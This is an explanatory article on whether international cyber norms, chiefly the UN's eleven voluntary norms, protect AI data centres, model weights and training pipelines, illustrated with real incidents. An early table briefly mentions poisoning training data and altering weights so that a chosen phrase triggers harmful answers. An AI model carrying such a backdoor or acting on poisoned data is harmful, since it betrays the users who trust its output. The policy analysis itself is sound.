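# International norms against attacks on AI infrastructure

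## What AI infrastructure is and what a cyber norm does

International norms against attacks on AI infrastructure are shared expectations about what states should not do to the computers, models and data that artificial intelligence depends on. States have not yet generally agreed on a norm that names AI infrastructure. However, all UN members have endorsed eleven voluntary norms on the use of digital technology, which a UN expert group wrote in 2015. Some of these protect critical infrastructure, the facilities and systems that a state has judged essential to its public, economy or security. None mentions data centres, AI models or training data, so much of the subject consists of working out how far the norms cover them.

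AI infrastructure consists of the data centres, chips, model weights, training data, software, and power and network links used to build and run AI systems. An attacker can target the data centre, the model or the training pipeline.

### Data centres, models and training pipelines

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers. One that serves AI holds racks of servers fitted with accelerators, which are chips that perform the many multiplications a model needs. A fast internal network lets thousands of these chips work on a single job. The site also has cooling equipment, transformers, batteries and backup generators, and it is connected to the power grid and to fibre-optic cables. Operators control the cooling and power with separate software, so an attacker who cannot reach the servers may still be able to shut them down through those systems.

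Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of the largest data centers and rent out computing time on them. Other firms construct data centers and lease them to tenants who supply the chips. Utilities own the power lines, and telecommunications companies own most of the cables.

A model is a set of files. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and smaller ones describe how to assemble the weights into a working program. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It fits on a portable drive, although training it may have occupied thousands of chips for months. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's knowledge. The developer normally owns the weights and keeps them secret, but every group of machines that answers users' questions has a copy,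 and these machines are often spread across several countries. Some developers publish their weights, so nobody needs to steal them, but an attacker could still tamper with the copy that others download.

The training pipeline is the chain of data, code, tools and computing jobs used to produce a finished model. Engineers first collect text, images and computer code, much of it from the public web, then filter out junk and duplicates and cut the text into short units called tokens. During the training run, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. At intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights, so that a crash does not erase months of work. Engineers then train the model in shorter rounds on examples that people or other models have written or graded, and test it before release.

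Several parties control parts of this chain. The developer owns the training code and selects the data, but outsiders own the web pages, volunteers maintain many of the software libraries, and contractors often supply the graded examples. An attacker can reach the chain through any of these other parties without breaking into the developer's systems.

Cyber norms apply to states, but companies own most of the likely targets, which complicates any agreement between governments. A hospital in one country may depend on a model that a company from a second country runs on servers in a third. If an attack shuts down the servers, it is not obvious which of the three governments should complain.

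### Stopping, stealing and corrupting

Security engineers sort attacks by the property they damage. An attack on availability stops a service, an attack on confidentiality steals something secret, and an attack on integrity corrupts something that people trust. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) uses the same terms when it suggests that states ban the introduction of hidden functions that may compromise the "confidentiality, integrity and availability" of systems and networks. The examples in the table are illustrations, not records of particular incidents.

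| Target | Stopping a service | Stealing a secret | Corrupting something trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Malicious code disables the cooling controls and the servers shut down | An intruder copies customers' files from shared machines | An attacker replaces the low-level software on the servers with a version that hides a way back in |
| Model | An attacker encrypts every copy of the weights that the operator can load | An insider copies the weights and takes them to a rival | An attacker alters the weights so that a chosen phrase triggers harmful answers |
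| Training pipeline | An attacker wipes the checkpoints of a run in progress | A spy takes the training code and the record of which data worked | An attacker plants false text on web pages that the developer will collect |

The last cell is a case of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants data in a model's training material so that the model behaves wrongly or as the attacker wants. One operation can also fall into several cells. For instance, ransomware gangs often copy a victim's files before encrypting them, then demand money both to decrypt the files and to keep the copies private.

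The harms differ in how soon the victim notices and in how much can be undone. Users notice a service outage within minutes, and the operator can usually restore the service. Theft leaves the owner with the original, so it may go unnoticed for months, and no one can recall the stolen copy. Corruption works only while the victim still trusts the corrupted system, so the attacker has good reason to keep the damage small and hidden. A norm whose test is visible disruption will therefore fit outages, in the first column of the table, much better than theft or corruption.

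A bomb or a severed cable can also stop a data centre, but the UN norms cover only states' use of digital technology. The UN Charter's limits on force and the law of armed conflict, the binding rules on how war is fought, apply to bombing.

### How a norm differs from a law

A cyber norm is a voluntary, non-binding expectation of how states should behave when using digital technology. Under international law, which is binding, a state that breaks a treaty it has joined or a rule of customary law commits an internationally wrongful act. It must stop and make reparation for the damage, and the injured state may press it to do so through countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful. A state that disregards a norm without breaking any law incurs no such liability. Other governments can criticise it, expel its diplomats or reduce cooperation, but they were free to do so anyway.

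The drafters were careful not to present the norms as new law. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which contains the eleven norms, states that norms are not meant to restrict anything that international law otherwise allows. A later group of experts repeated this in 2021 and added that norms and existing law "sit alongside each other". In the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), all UN members reaffirmed that norms do not replace or alter legal obligations but give "additional specific guidance".

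A norm that forbids nothing that was lawful before can still add precision. The law that governs a cyberattack in peacetime consists mostly of broad principles, such as respect for sovereignty, non-intervention in another state's internal affairs and the ban on the threat or use of force, and governments disagree about when a digital operation violates them. A norm names a specific kind of conduct. It also gives other states a standard they can use to "assess the activities and intentions of States", in the words of the 2015 experts, without first winning a legal argument. Several of the norms also concern cooperation, such as answering a request for help or reporting a software flaw, where general law offers little.

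Suppose one state's hackers shut down a data centre abroad, routing the attack through rented servers in a third country. The victim's lawyers would ask whether, under international law, the shutdown violated sovereignty, amounted to unlawful intervention or, if the damage was grave enough, counted as a use of force. The norms add a procedure for involving the third country. Under the 2021 guidance, the victim should notify that country, which should acknowledge receipt and make every reasonable effort to help establish whether someone has committed a wrongful act. Acknowledging the notice does not mean accepting the victim's account, and the notice alone does not make the third country responsible for the attack.

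Norms often differ from legal rules in a single verb, using "should" where legal rules use "must", and delegations scrutinise drafts that mix the two. In one sentence of the 2021 report, the experts affirmed that states *must* not use proxies to commit wrongful acts and *should* seek to ensure that non-state groups do not use their territory for such acts. In *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (2026), Andraz Kastelic of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research describes Russia arguing that accusations of a cyberattack "must be proven", whereas the experts had agreed only that states should substantiate them.

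Governments disagree about whether some norms are also legal obligations. One of the eleven norms is due diligence, the expectation that a state does not knowingly let its territory be used for wrongful digital acts against others. Israel and Portugal treat it only as a norm, according to Kastelic, while the Netherlands, the European Union and Iran hold that it is a legal obligation, so a state that ignored it would bear international responsibility.

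Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua have argued that voluntary norms cannot keep the peace, and Russia added that they benefit only states with more developed digital capabilities. Canada, Germany, Estonia, Poland and the United States replied that the real problem is poor compliance with what states have already agreed to.

### The eleven norms

The UN General Assembly took up information security in 1998, with a first draft resolution on the subject. Small groups of governmental experts have done most of the drafting since then. The first group failed to agree on a report in 2004. The second noted in 2010 that states lacked a shared understanding of the norms in this field and recommended that they discuss them. The third concluded in 2013 that international law applies to the use of information and communications technologies (ICTs), the UN's term for digital technology.

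The fourth group had experts from 20 states, including China, Russia and the United States, and met four times between July 2014 and June 2015. Unlike its predecessor, it discussed law and voluntary norms under separate headings, and it listed the norms in paragraph 13 of its report, lettered (a) to (k). Grigsby wrote in *The 2015 GGE Report*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the news outlet Politico had called the group's report a "breakthrough" because it contained norms the US government had been promoting.

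The wider UN membership endorsed the experts' report on 23 December 2015, when the General Assembly adopted the resolution *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2015) without a vote. It called on member states to be guided by the report. A fifth group of experts ended without agreement in 2017. The sixth, with experts from 25 states, wrote several paragraphs of guidance on each norm in 2021. That December, the General Assembly adopted a second resolution without a vote, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2021), which also covers this guidance.

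Adoption without a vote is weaker than a signature, because a government can let a text pass that it doesn't much like. Cuba and Iran have since complained that a group of 20 was too narrow to represent everyone. Even so, Kastelic found no record of any state explicitly opposing the norms during the 2021–2025 talks, which were open to all members.

The list below paraphrases the norms and includes the main points of the 2021 guidance where they matter. Bold letters mark the seven norms relevant to AI infrastructure.

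- (a) States should cooperate to make the use of ICTs more stable and secure, and to prevent practices that endanger peace.
- (b) After an incident, states should weigh all the relevant information, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution (establishing who carried out an attack) and the scale of the consequences.
- **(c)** States should not knowingly let anyone use their territory to commit internationally wrongful acts by digital means. A state that learns of such an act should take reasonable steps within its capacity to end it, but no one expects it to monitor everything on its networks. Rented servers in a data centre are an obvious launching point.
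- (d) States should consider how best to share information, help one another and prosecute terrorists and criminals who use ICTs.
- (e) States should respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression, as they secure their use of ICTs.
- **(f)** A state should not carry out or knowingly back digital operations that breach its duties under international law and that deliberately damage critical infrastructure or otherwise hinder it in serving the public. For an AI data centre, much depends on whether it counts as critical.
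- **(g)** States should protect their own critical infrastructure from digital threats. Those that host facilities serving other countries could encourage cross-border cooperation with the owners and operators.
- **(h)** States should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under digital attack, and to requests to curb attacks that come from their own territory. The helper does not have to guarantee a result.
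- **(i)** States should take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain for digital products sound, and should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and harmful hidden functions. Chips and software libraries for AI fall within this readily; a training dataset is a less certain case.
- **(j)** States should encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly, and should share what they know about remedies. A flaw in software that many AI developers use is the kind of thing the norm has in view.
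- **(k)** States should not harm the information systems of another state's authorised emergency response teams, the specialists who handle serious digital incidents, and should not use their own teams for attacks. A data centre operator might need such a team's help to recover.

Only (f) and (k) directly prohibit a state from attacking something. The rest deal mostly with care and cooperation, which depend on a state's capacity as well as its willingness. The 2015 experts conceded that developing countries might not be able to carry out some of the measures until they had acquired that capacity.

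The norms cover the three harms unevenly. Norm (f) is closest to covering attacks that stop a service and norm (i) to covering those that corrupt a product, but no norm deals directly with the theft of secrets. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms* lists refraining from cyber espionage among the things the norms include, but the word "espionage" does not appear in any of the eleven. China's proposals of December 2021 included a norm against stealing important data from other states' critical infrastructure, which suggests that the existing norms did not already cover such theft. States did not adopt the proposed norm.

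### What states agreed about AI in 2025

*Existing and potential threats* (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026) reports that delegations to these talks spoke mainly of "new and emerging technologies" in general before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 El Salvador, Germany, Singapore, Kenya and others began to raise specific dangers, mostly misuses of AI such as writing malware or spreading misinformation. Fewer delegations spoke of AI systems as things that attackers could exploit. China, Russia and a group of like-minded states objected that AI lay outside the working group's mandate and belonged in other UN bodies.

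The working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, and the text reflects that disagreement. In the main passage on AI, paragraph 26 of the annex, states first observed that technologies are neutral in themselves. They then noted that AI models had lowered the barriers to malicious activity, through AI-generated malware and deepfakes. In one further sentence, states treated AI as something to protect, stressing the need to ensure "the safety and security of AI systems" and of "the data used to train AI models".

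This sentence is the closest thing to agreed UN language on attacks against AI infrastructure, but it appears in the report's section on threats. The section on norms, which restates (c) and (f) to (i), doesn't mention AI. The sentence has no "states should" and leaves open whether governments, developers or both are to ensure the security in question. It names AI systems and training data separately, which makes it hard to argue later that states had only finished products in mind. Neither section mentions model weights, though an ordinary reading of "AI systems" would include them.

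In paragraph 20, states expressed concern that data centres and cloud computing services, along with industrial control systems and other equipment, are increasingly vulnerable to malicious activity that "may have widespread consequences". The paragraph covers the buildings in which AI runs, though it does not refer specifically to AI. Paragraph 27 adds that data protection and data security matter more as AI, cloud computing and connected devices accumulate data.

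A delegate can cite these passages as evidence that every UN member has accepted that the problem exists, but they do not show that any member has promised to refrain from anything. South Africa sought such a promise in 2024, when, according to Kastelic's record of the talks, it proposed a new norm against "AI-powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems". States did not reach consensus on it or on any other new norm. The 2025 report notes only that several proposals are "still being discussed", and leaves them to the Global Mechanism, the permanent UN forum that began work in 2026.

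## Deciding whether AI infrastructure counts as critical infrastructure

Norms (f), (g) and (h) give the strongest protection of the eleven, but only to critical infrastructure. A government can therefore invoke norm (f) after a digital attack on a data centre only if the data centre counts as critical. Under the United Nations guidance of 2021, each state, rather than an international body, determines which infrastructure it deems critical "within its jurisdiction", following its own priorities and methods.

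The guidance lists health care, energy, power generation, water and sanitation, education, commercial and financial services, transport, telecommunications and elections as examples. It also includes infrastructure that serves several states, such as the technical systems that keep the internet as a whole running. It mentions neither data centres nor AI. However, the experts wrote that their list does not stop a state from designating other infrastructure as critical, and that leaving something off does not condone attacks on it. A UN working group's report in the Cyber Policy Portal database likewise calls the choice each state's "prerogative".

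A state can therefore bring AI infrastructure under the norms by its own decision, without a United Nations vote, but other governments may never learn of that decision. The guidance sets up no register of designations, so a state accused of breaching norm (f) could reply that it had no way of knowing the target was critical. The CyberPeace Institute, a non-governmental organisation in Geneva, notes that national approaches vary significantly and urges states to publish the categories they protect. Publishing categories rather than addresses avoids giving attackers a list of targets.

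A proposal in the Cyber Policy Portal asks states to agree on a common definition of critical infrastructure, as a step toward prohibiting deliberate digital attacks on anything it covers. A shared definition would make clear what is protected, but it might well leave out AI. At the first session of the Global Mechanism in July 2026, Pakistan asked for a commitment that critical infrastructure, "especially healthcare, energy, and water", stay off limits in peace and conflict, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Negotiators who want a short list that everyone accepts will probably start with sectors like these.

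The 2021 guidance offers some protection even to infrastructure that no state has designated as critical. It encourages states to review their own digital operations for effects on another state's critical infrastructure "or the delivery of essential public services". A government planning to disable a cloud site that hosts a hospital's records should therefore consider the effects on the hospital.

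### How governments classify data centres and AI

The United Kingdom classed data centres as critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024. The press release announcing the change, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, applies the status to the buildings and to the cloud operators that use them, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but does not mention AI models. The government promised the sector a dedicated team of officials and priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre.

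This status did not come with security duties. *Data centres*, a UK government policy paper updated in March 2026, acknowledges that there were still no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would introduce them, with the communications regulator Ofcom supervising. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The 2024 announcement should be enough for norm (f), since the UN guidance lets each state decide what is critical and does not make regulation a condition.

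Baroness Kidron, a member of the Lords, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services regulated by the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Her amendment appears in the August 2026 list of amendments. According to the accompanying note, it probes whether the bill's definition covers large language models and chatbots.

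The European Union's NIS2 directive, a 2022 law on the security of networks and information systems, lists digital infrastructure among its sectors of high criticality. The sector includes data centre and cloud computing services. The directive does not count a data centre that a company owns and runs for its own purposes as a data centre service, and it does not list AI models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not classify either as critical infrastructure.

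In the United States, a 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The federal government sorts these into sixteen sectors, including information technology and communications. Cloud companies fall largely within the information technology sector, but neither data centres nor AI has its own sector.

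*The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on the president to create a critical infrastructure sector for AI. The sector would include AI developers and their model weights, data centres, makers of specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver models to customers. Unlike any of the government measures described here, the proposal would expressly cover models themselves.

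China's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure list industries such as communications, energy, transport, water, finance, public services and defence technology. The ministries responsible for these industries identify the important networks and systems and notify their operators. They consider how much the operator's core business depends on the system, what harm a failure or data leak would cause, and how much other industries would be affected. The rules could cover a data centre, a cloud platform or a system running a model, although a foreign government might not know which ones China had chosen. Because the test counts leaks as harm, it also covers theft, which a test based on outages would not.

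Russia's 2017 law on critical information infrastructure similarly starts from the owner's field, and its list includes science as well as health, communications, energy and banking. Ghana told the Global Mechanism that it had identified thirteen sectors in which operators must register their infrastructure and undergo regular audits.

| Measure | Building | Cloud service | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
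| UK designation, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| EU NIS2 directive | Yes, if it serves other organisations | Yes | Not listed |
| US sector list | No separate sector | Largely, under information technology | Not listed |
| US proposal, August 2026 | Yes | Yes, where it delivers AI | Yes, including the weights |
| China's 2021 regulations | If a ministry identifies it | If a ministry identifies it | Not named, but a system running one could qualify |

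The differences can be arbitrary from an attacker's point of view. Britain has treated space as a critical sector since 2015. The United States considered adding a space sector but decided against it in 2024 because, officials said, space was already part of so many other sectors. A satellite operator may therefore fall under the space sector in Britain but have to qualify under another sector in the United States, though an attack on it would do the same harm.

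### Facility, service, size or dependence

A government can designate critical infrastructure by type of facility, type of service, size, or whether other sectors depend on it. Most schemes combine these criteria.

Designating by facility is the simplest approach. The UK policy paper describes a data centre as a structure with a hall for computing equipment, together with its power, cooling, security and backup systems. A foreign military planner can recognise such a building, and the definition covers its cooling controls as well as its servers. But the building's function is a poor guide to its importance. The same hall may store both holiday photographs and patient records, and the operator may not know which of its tenants' machines hold the patient records.

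A test based on services still applies when the work moves between buildings. It also fits norm (f), part of which concerns infrastructure that provides "services to the public". An attacker who disables a cloud company's login software could cut off thousands of customers without damaging a building. The test is hard to apply because it requires deciding which services are essential. The UK's list of regulated digital services includes search engines, but Baroness Kidron had to ask about chatbots, which many people now use for the same purpose.

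The UK bill would cover data centres with a rated IT load (the power supplied to their computing equipment in normal operation) of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the site serves only its owner. NIS2's threshold is based mainly on company size and generally starts with medium-sized firms, those with roughly 50 staff or more. A training campus with few employees could therefore rank low on NIS2's scale and very high on the UK's. Size is easy to measure, but neither threshold measures the consequences of disruption. The British government says it will be able to adjust the bill's scope as technology and risks change.

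Another of Baroness Kidron's amendments addressed this weakness. It would let Ofcom bring a data centre of any size into scope if an incident there would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. Ofcom would consider the centre's customers and its links to essential services. A test of dependence like this comes closest to the reason for protecting critical infrastructure, and it can also cover software, which a test based on buildings would miss. In the summer of 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted software in 60% of Britain's general practices, according to the government, although no data centre failed.

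Dependence is hard to trace, however. A hospital may buy a note-taking program from a small company. That company pays a developer for access to a model, which runs on a cloud company's servers in somebody else's building. Lords Arbuthnot and Clement-Jones proposed an amendment in the UK Parliament that would let regulators follow such chains by covering suppliers on which an essential service "materially depends", whether directly or through intermediaries. A foreign state cannot demand the contracts as a regulator can, and may plausibly say that it did not know a hospital depended on the servers.

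For a norm between states, it is probably best to count an AI site as critical infrastructure if it exceeds a published size threshold, or if it is smaller but essential services depend on it. The threshold gives outsiders fair warning about the larger sites. For the smaller ones, a government should announce before an attack what kind of dependence qualifies.

### Whether a broad label protects anything

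Critics of long lists argue that the label protects less as it covers more. A government has a limited number of inspectors and emergency staff, so it cannot give priority to every data centre. The argument is more serious in diplomacy, where states decide for themselves what is critical, so any of them could designate its entire technology industry. Its rivals would probably ignore a claim that broad, and might then take its claims about hospitals less seriously too.

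US officials applied some of this reasoning when they turned down two candidates in 2024. A separate space sector made little sense to them because so many existing sectors already included space systems, and they did not think the risks to the bioeconomy, the industries built on biology, were distinctive enough. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency for protecting such infrastructure, had proposed four conditions for a new sector:

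- its parts serve a common function;
- disruption would be debilitating;
- existing rules do not manage the risk adequately;
- designation would bring useful coordination.

Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI meets the conditions that the other two did not. The group argues that no existing authority governs AI's risks at the necessary scale, and that the dangers are unusual because attackers can poison training data or steal model weights, and a flaw in one widely used model can spread to everything built on it. The group also wants the government to identify "systemically important entities" within the sector so that officials know where to concentrate their efforts.

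This answers the domestic objection fairly well but the diplomatic one less well, because two of CISA's four conditions concern how the US government organises itself. Whether an agency already supervises a data centre doesn't change how much patients would suffer if someone shut it down. The proposed sector is also very wide, ranging from chip factories to the power plants on data centre campuses. Another state could reasonably accept that the United States wants to coordinate the whole sector and still doubt that each part deserves protection under norm (f).

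A better reply is that norm (f) covers only unlawful activity that does damage or impairs a service, so a broad designation does not turn every stolen password into a violation. A broad designation does make it harder to tell which violations matter most, which is a good reason to have an inner tier and publish its criteria.

### Three facilities under each test

The tests give the same result in easy cases but different results for AI. Three invented but realistic facilities in Britain can illustrate this. The first is a cloud site with a rated IT load of 5 megawatts that runs the records of three hospitals and the payment systems of two banks. The second is a 20-megawatt cluster in a rented building that answers queries for a popular chatbot, whose developer has several similar clusters elsewhere. The third is a 150-megawatt campus that a developer owns and is using to train a model nobody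 uses yet. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US utility, agreed in November 2024 to supply the same amount of power to the AI company xAI's campus in Memphis, and some later campuses are much larger.

| Test | Hospital and bank site | Query cluster | Training campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a data centre? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it provide an essential service? | Yes | To the public, yes; whether it is essential is disputed | No |
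| Is it above the UK size threshold? | Yes, 5 times | Yes, 20 times | Yes, 15 times the threshold for own-use sites |
| Do other sectors depend on it? | Yes | It depends on the users and on spare capacity | Not yet |

The hospital and bank site passes every test, and a failure in Britain shows what losing it could mean. In July 2022, two data centres serving a health service trust failed in a heatwave. Most clinical IT systems at three hospitals went down, along with related community services, and the trust spent £1.4 million on unplanned technology costs. An attacker who disabled the cooling could cause similar disruption. The result of the size test, however, depends on who owns and uses the site. If the hospitals owned the 5-megawatt site and used it only for themselves, it would fall below the 10-megawatt threshold that would then apply, and its protection would depend on the hospitals'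 own status.

The query cluster has far more users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, but popularity is weak evidence of dependence. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of US federal employees reported using AI applications daily or several times a week, but the figure does not show how many could do their jobs without them for a day. A regulator would need to know whether a hospital or a grid operator had built the model into work that cannot wait, and how quickly it could switch to another model.

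If the developer can send queries to its other sites, losing one cluster may only slow the answers. But an attack on the software that manages all the clusters, or on the copies of the weights they load, could stop the service everywhere. It therefore makes more sense for the regulator to designate the whole service, including the model and its management software, than any one building.

The training campus is the hard case because the tests give conflicting results. It is the most important of the three by size, but it does not qualify by service or dependence, since switching it off would not interrupt anything the public uses. It would also fall outside NIS2 because it is an in-house data centre. It might meet the US definition, but only if the government could show that losing it would be debilitating for national security or the economy, and a delay to an untested model is weak evidence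 of that.

Norm (f) is ambiguous on this point. It covers activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" the infrastructure's service to the public. The campus provides no public service, so an attack on it could not impair one. If the government has designated the campus as critical infrastructure, an attack could still fall under the first half of the sentence, which refers only to damage. But the word "otherwise" weakens that reading, because it suggests that the drafters thought of damage as one way of interrupting a service.

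There is a case for designating the campus anyway. It represents months of work and a great deal of money, and its status could change quickly because the developer might release the model a few weeks later, or use the same chips to answer queries for an older one. An annual list would lag behind such changes. But one could say much the same of a pharmaceutical laboratory or an aircraft factory. Foreign governments may also suspect that the label protects a strategic lead rather than the public, and a rival that fears the new model has the most reason to reject the label.

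An attack on a data centre campus could harm the public even before anyone uses its model. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that when very large data centres disconnect unexpectedly, the sudden loss of demand can destabilise a regional power system. An attack that disconnected the campus from the grid could therefore cause blackouts in nearby towns. Almost every list of critical infrastructure includes the power grid, so the victim would not have to prove that the model was also critical.

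Under the present wording, a state has a strong claim when an attack on a training campus spills over into the grid or into services that share the site, and a weaker one when the only loss is the training run. It can strengthen the weaker claim by designating such campuses as critical infrastructure in advance and explaining why, but it should expect other states to dispute its reasons.

### AI hosted in another country

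All three facilities were in the country that wanted to protect them, but many governments will want to protect facilities that are abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski report in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI systems. Hospitals and banks elsewhere may come to depend on data centres that their own governments have no power to designate as critical infrastructure.

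Suppose a bank in Ghana uses a model that runs in Ireland. Ghana can designate the bank and the cable landing station that connects it as critical infrastructure, but not the data centre, which is under Ireland's jurisdiction. If Ireland has designated the data centre, an attack on it could breach norm (f) even if most of the harm fell in Ghana, because the norm does not specify whose public the infrastructure must serve. If Ireland has not designated it, Ghana has to base its case on the harm to its bank, which the attacker may not have intended.

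Some governments extend their rules to foreign suppliers. The UK bill would let regulators designate operators of essential services wherever they are established, according to Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with cyber security and resilience bill*, and impose security duties on "critical suppliers". NIS2 requires non-EU cloud providers that offer services in the EU to appoint a representative in a member state. These measures give a government some authority over the company, but they do not settle whether a third state should regard the company's data centre abroad as that government's critical infrastructure.

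The host state is better placed to close the gap. It could go beyond the cross-border cooperation that the guidance on norm (g) suggests and agree to designate as critical infrastructure the sites that a partner's hospitals or banks rely on. The partner would have to disclose which services depend on those sites, and it may hesitate to reveal its weak points even to a friendly government.

Designating AI infrastructure as critical would not protect users abroad from the actions of the host state. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic temporarily disabled the models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Although the effect looked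 much like that of a cyberattack to those users, norm (f) would not apply, because it concerns harmful digital activity and the US had applied its export laws to a company in its own territory.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, as a fallback. A state that runs such a model in a domestic data centre can also designate it as critical infrastructure, because the machines serving its hospitals would be within its jurisdiction. The state would still rely on foreign chips and on the model's developer.

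## Cyberattacks that shut down data centres

When a government designates a data centre as critical infrastructure, norm (f) covers it. A digital attack on the site then breaches the norm only if a state is behind it, it violates international law, and it damages the site or impairs its service to the public. The July 2022 attack on the Albanian government's network is a good test of these conditions because it happened in peacetime and the United States used the wording of norm (f) to condemn Iran for it.

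### Attacks on Albania and on a Russian cloud company

According to the FBI and CISA's *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022), Iranian state hackers entered the Albanian government's network through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software about 14 months before the attack. They periodically copied email for about a year. In May and June 2022 they mapped the network and collected passwords, and in July they began to encrypt files. When Albania's defenders responded, the hackers started wiping whole disks.

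Albania's government IT agency closed access to online public services. The country provided 95% of its government services online, according to CCDCOE's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*, a case record kept by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. The lost services included paying utility bills, booking medical appointments and enrolling children in school, according to Digital Watch's *Iran is condemned by the United Kingdom for cyberattack on Albania*. The attack hit a government network rather than a commercial data centre, but citizens lost services much as they would have if the data centre hosting them had shut down.

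A group calling itself HomeLand Justice claimed the attack and implied that its members were Albanian. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada blamed Iran. Albania shelters about 3,000 people associated with an Iranian opposition group, the MEK, and the hackers had left messages against the MEK on officials' screens. Iran rejected the accusation in its UN mission's *Reply to the statement by Albania; UNGA* (2022) and called itself the main victim of cyberattacks on infrastructure.

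A more recent attack did greater damage to a commercial host. On 1 November 2026 intruders reached the systems that Beget, one of Russia's largest hosting companies, used to manage its infrastructure, and ran scripts that erased data. *Cyberattack wipes cloud data at major Russian hosting provider Beget* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the scripts wiped customers' virtual servers and cloud storage, and that the company had to inspect more than 1,000 machines by hand. According to *Бэкапы уцелели только у половины* (Antipov, 2026), Beget later admitted that backups had survived for only about half, so some customers would not get all their data back.

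Nobody has publicly claimed responsibility for the Beget attack. Russia was at war with Ukraine at the time, so the law of armed conflict would apply if Ukraine carried it out. The method is still relevant to AI because developers also manage thousands of machines through shared software. An intruder who controlled that software could erase a model's weights and checkpoints, along with any backups within reach.

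### What norm (f) covers and what it leaves out

Norm (f) applies to a state that "conducts" a harmful operation, through its own soldiers or intelligence officers, or "knowingly supports" one, for example by giving a hacking group money, tools or targets. When hackers and officials work together, the distinction hardly matters. Data Center Dynamics' *Ukrainian hackers claim takedown of Russian data center* reports the group Blackjack's claim that it worked with Ukraine's security service in 2024 to destroy 300 terabytes of data at the Russian site OwenCloud. Journalists could not verify the claim, and this case too comes from wartime, but joint work of that kind would count as conducting or knowingly supporting an operation.

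Norm (f) does not cover criminals acting on their own. In June 2024 hackers encrypted systems at Indonesia's temporary national data centre in Surabaya and demanded $8 million, which the government refused to pay, according to The Record's *Indonesia national data centre hacked*. The attack affected 210 public institutions and disrupted immigration checks at airports, according to The Jakarta Post's *Ransomware attack puts pressure on govt to fix digital infrastructure* (2024). Although it closely fits the popular idea of a strike on critical infrastructure, the attack did not breach norm (f) unless a state knowingly supported the hackers. A government that tolerates such a gang without supporting it may fall short of norm (c), on due diligence.

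The words "intentionally damages" exclude accidents. If a state releases malware against one company and the malware spreads to a data centre by itself, the state can say it never meant to harm the data centre. The wording also leaves open whether the attacker need only intend to damage the machines or must also know that they are critical infrastructure. The second, stricter reading would protect an attacker who had not looked into what the site was for.

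It is also uncertain whether erasing data counts as damage when the hardware survives. Beget's servers could run again after the attack, but a customer whose records had gone would probably consider them damaged. This question matters less because the next phrase also covers an operation that "otherwise impairs" the use of critical infrastructure. That includes encrypting files, flooding a site with traffic or switching off its cooling, even if the operator can reverse the effects within hours.

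The norm should also cover shutdowns that an attack forces on the victim. Albania's own agency took public services offline, but only because hackers were in the network. If the norm excluded such shutdowns, attackers could easily evade it by forcing defenders to shut down their own systems.

It is also unclear whether "intentionally", which stands before "damages", applies to "impairs" as well. If it does not, a state could breach the norm by impairing a service through carelessness. The experts repeated the wording in the UN General Assembly's 2021 guidance without settling the question. The norm also sets no minimum duration or severity for the impairment, though the guidance refers to the consequences when infrastructure is "significantly impaired or damaged" and encourages states to classify incidents by scale and seriousness. A published scale would help to distinguish an afternoon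 of slow chatbot responses from a week without hospital records.

The norm covers impairment only if it affects services "to the public". Albania's case clearly met this condition because citizens used the services directly. Beget's customers were mostly small and medium-sized businesses, but the attack also disrupted a city administration's website and Russia's national product labelling system. It would be much harder to argue that a cluster a bank uses only for internal research provides services to the public.

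### Which binding rules a shutdown might break

Norm (f) covers only activity "contrary to" a state's "obligations under international law". A victim that reads the norm strictly must therefore identify a binding rule that the attacker broke before it can invoke the norm. The G7 countries' account of how they carry out the norm, in the Cyber Policy Portal, is correspondingly limited. Several have made clear that international law must govern their offensive cyber capabilities, but this does not commit them to leaving data centres alone.

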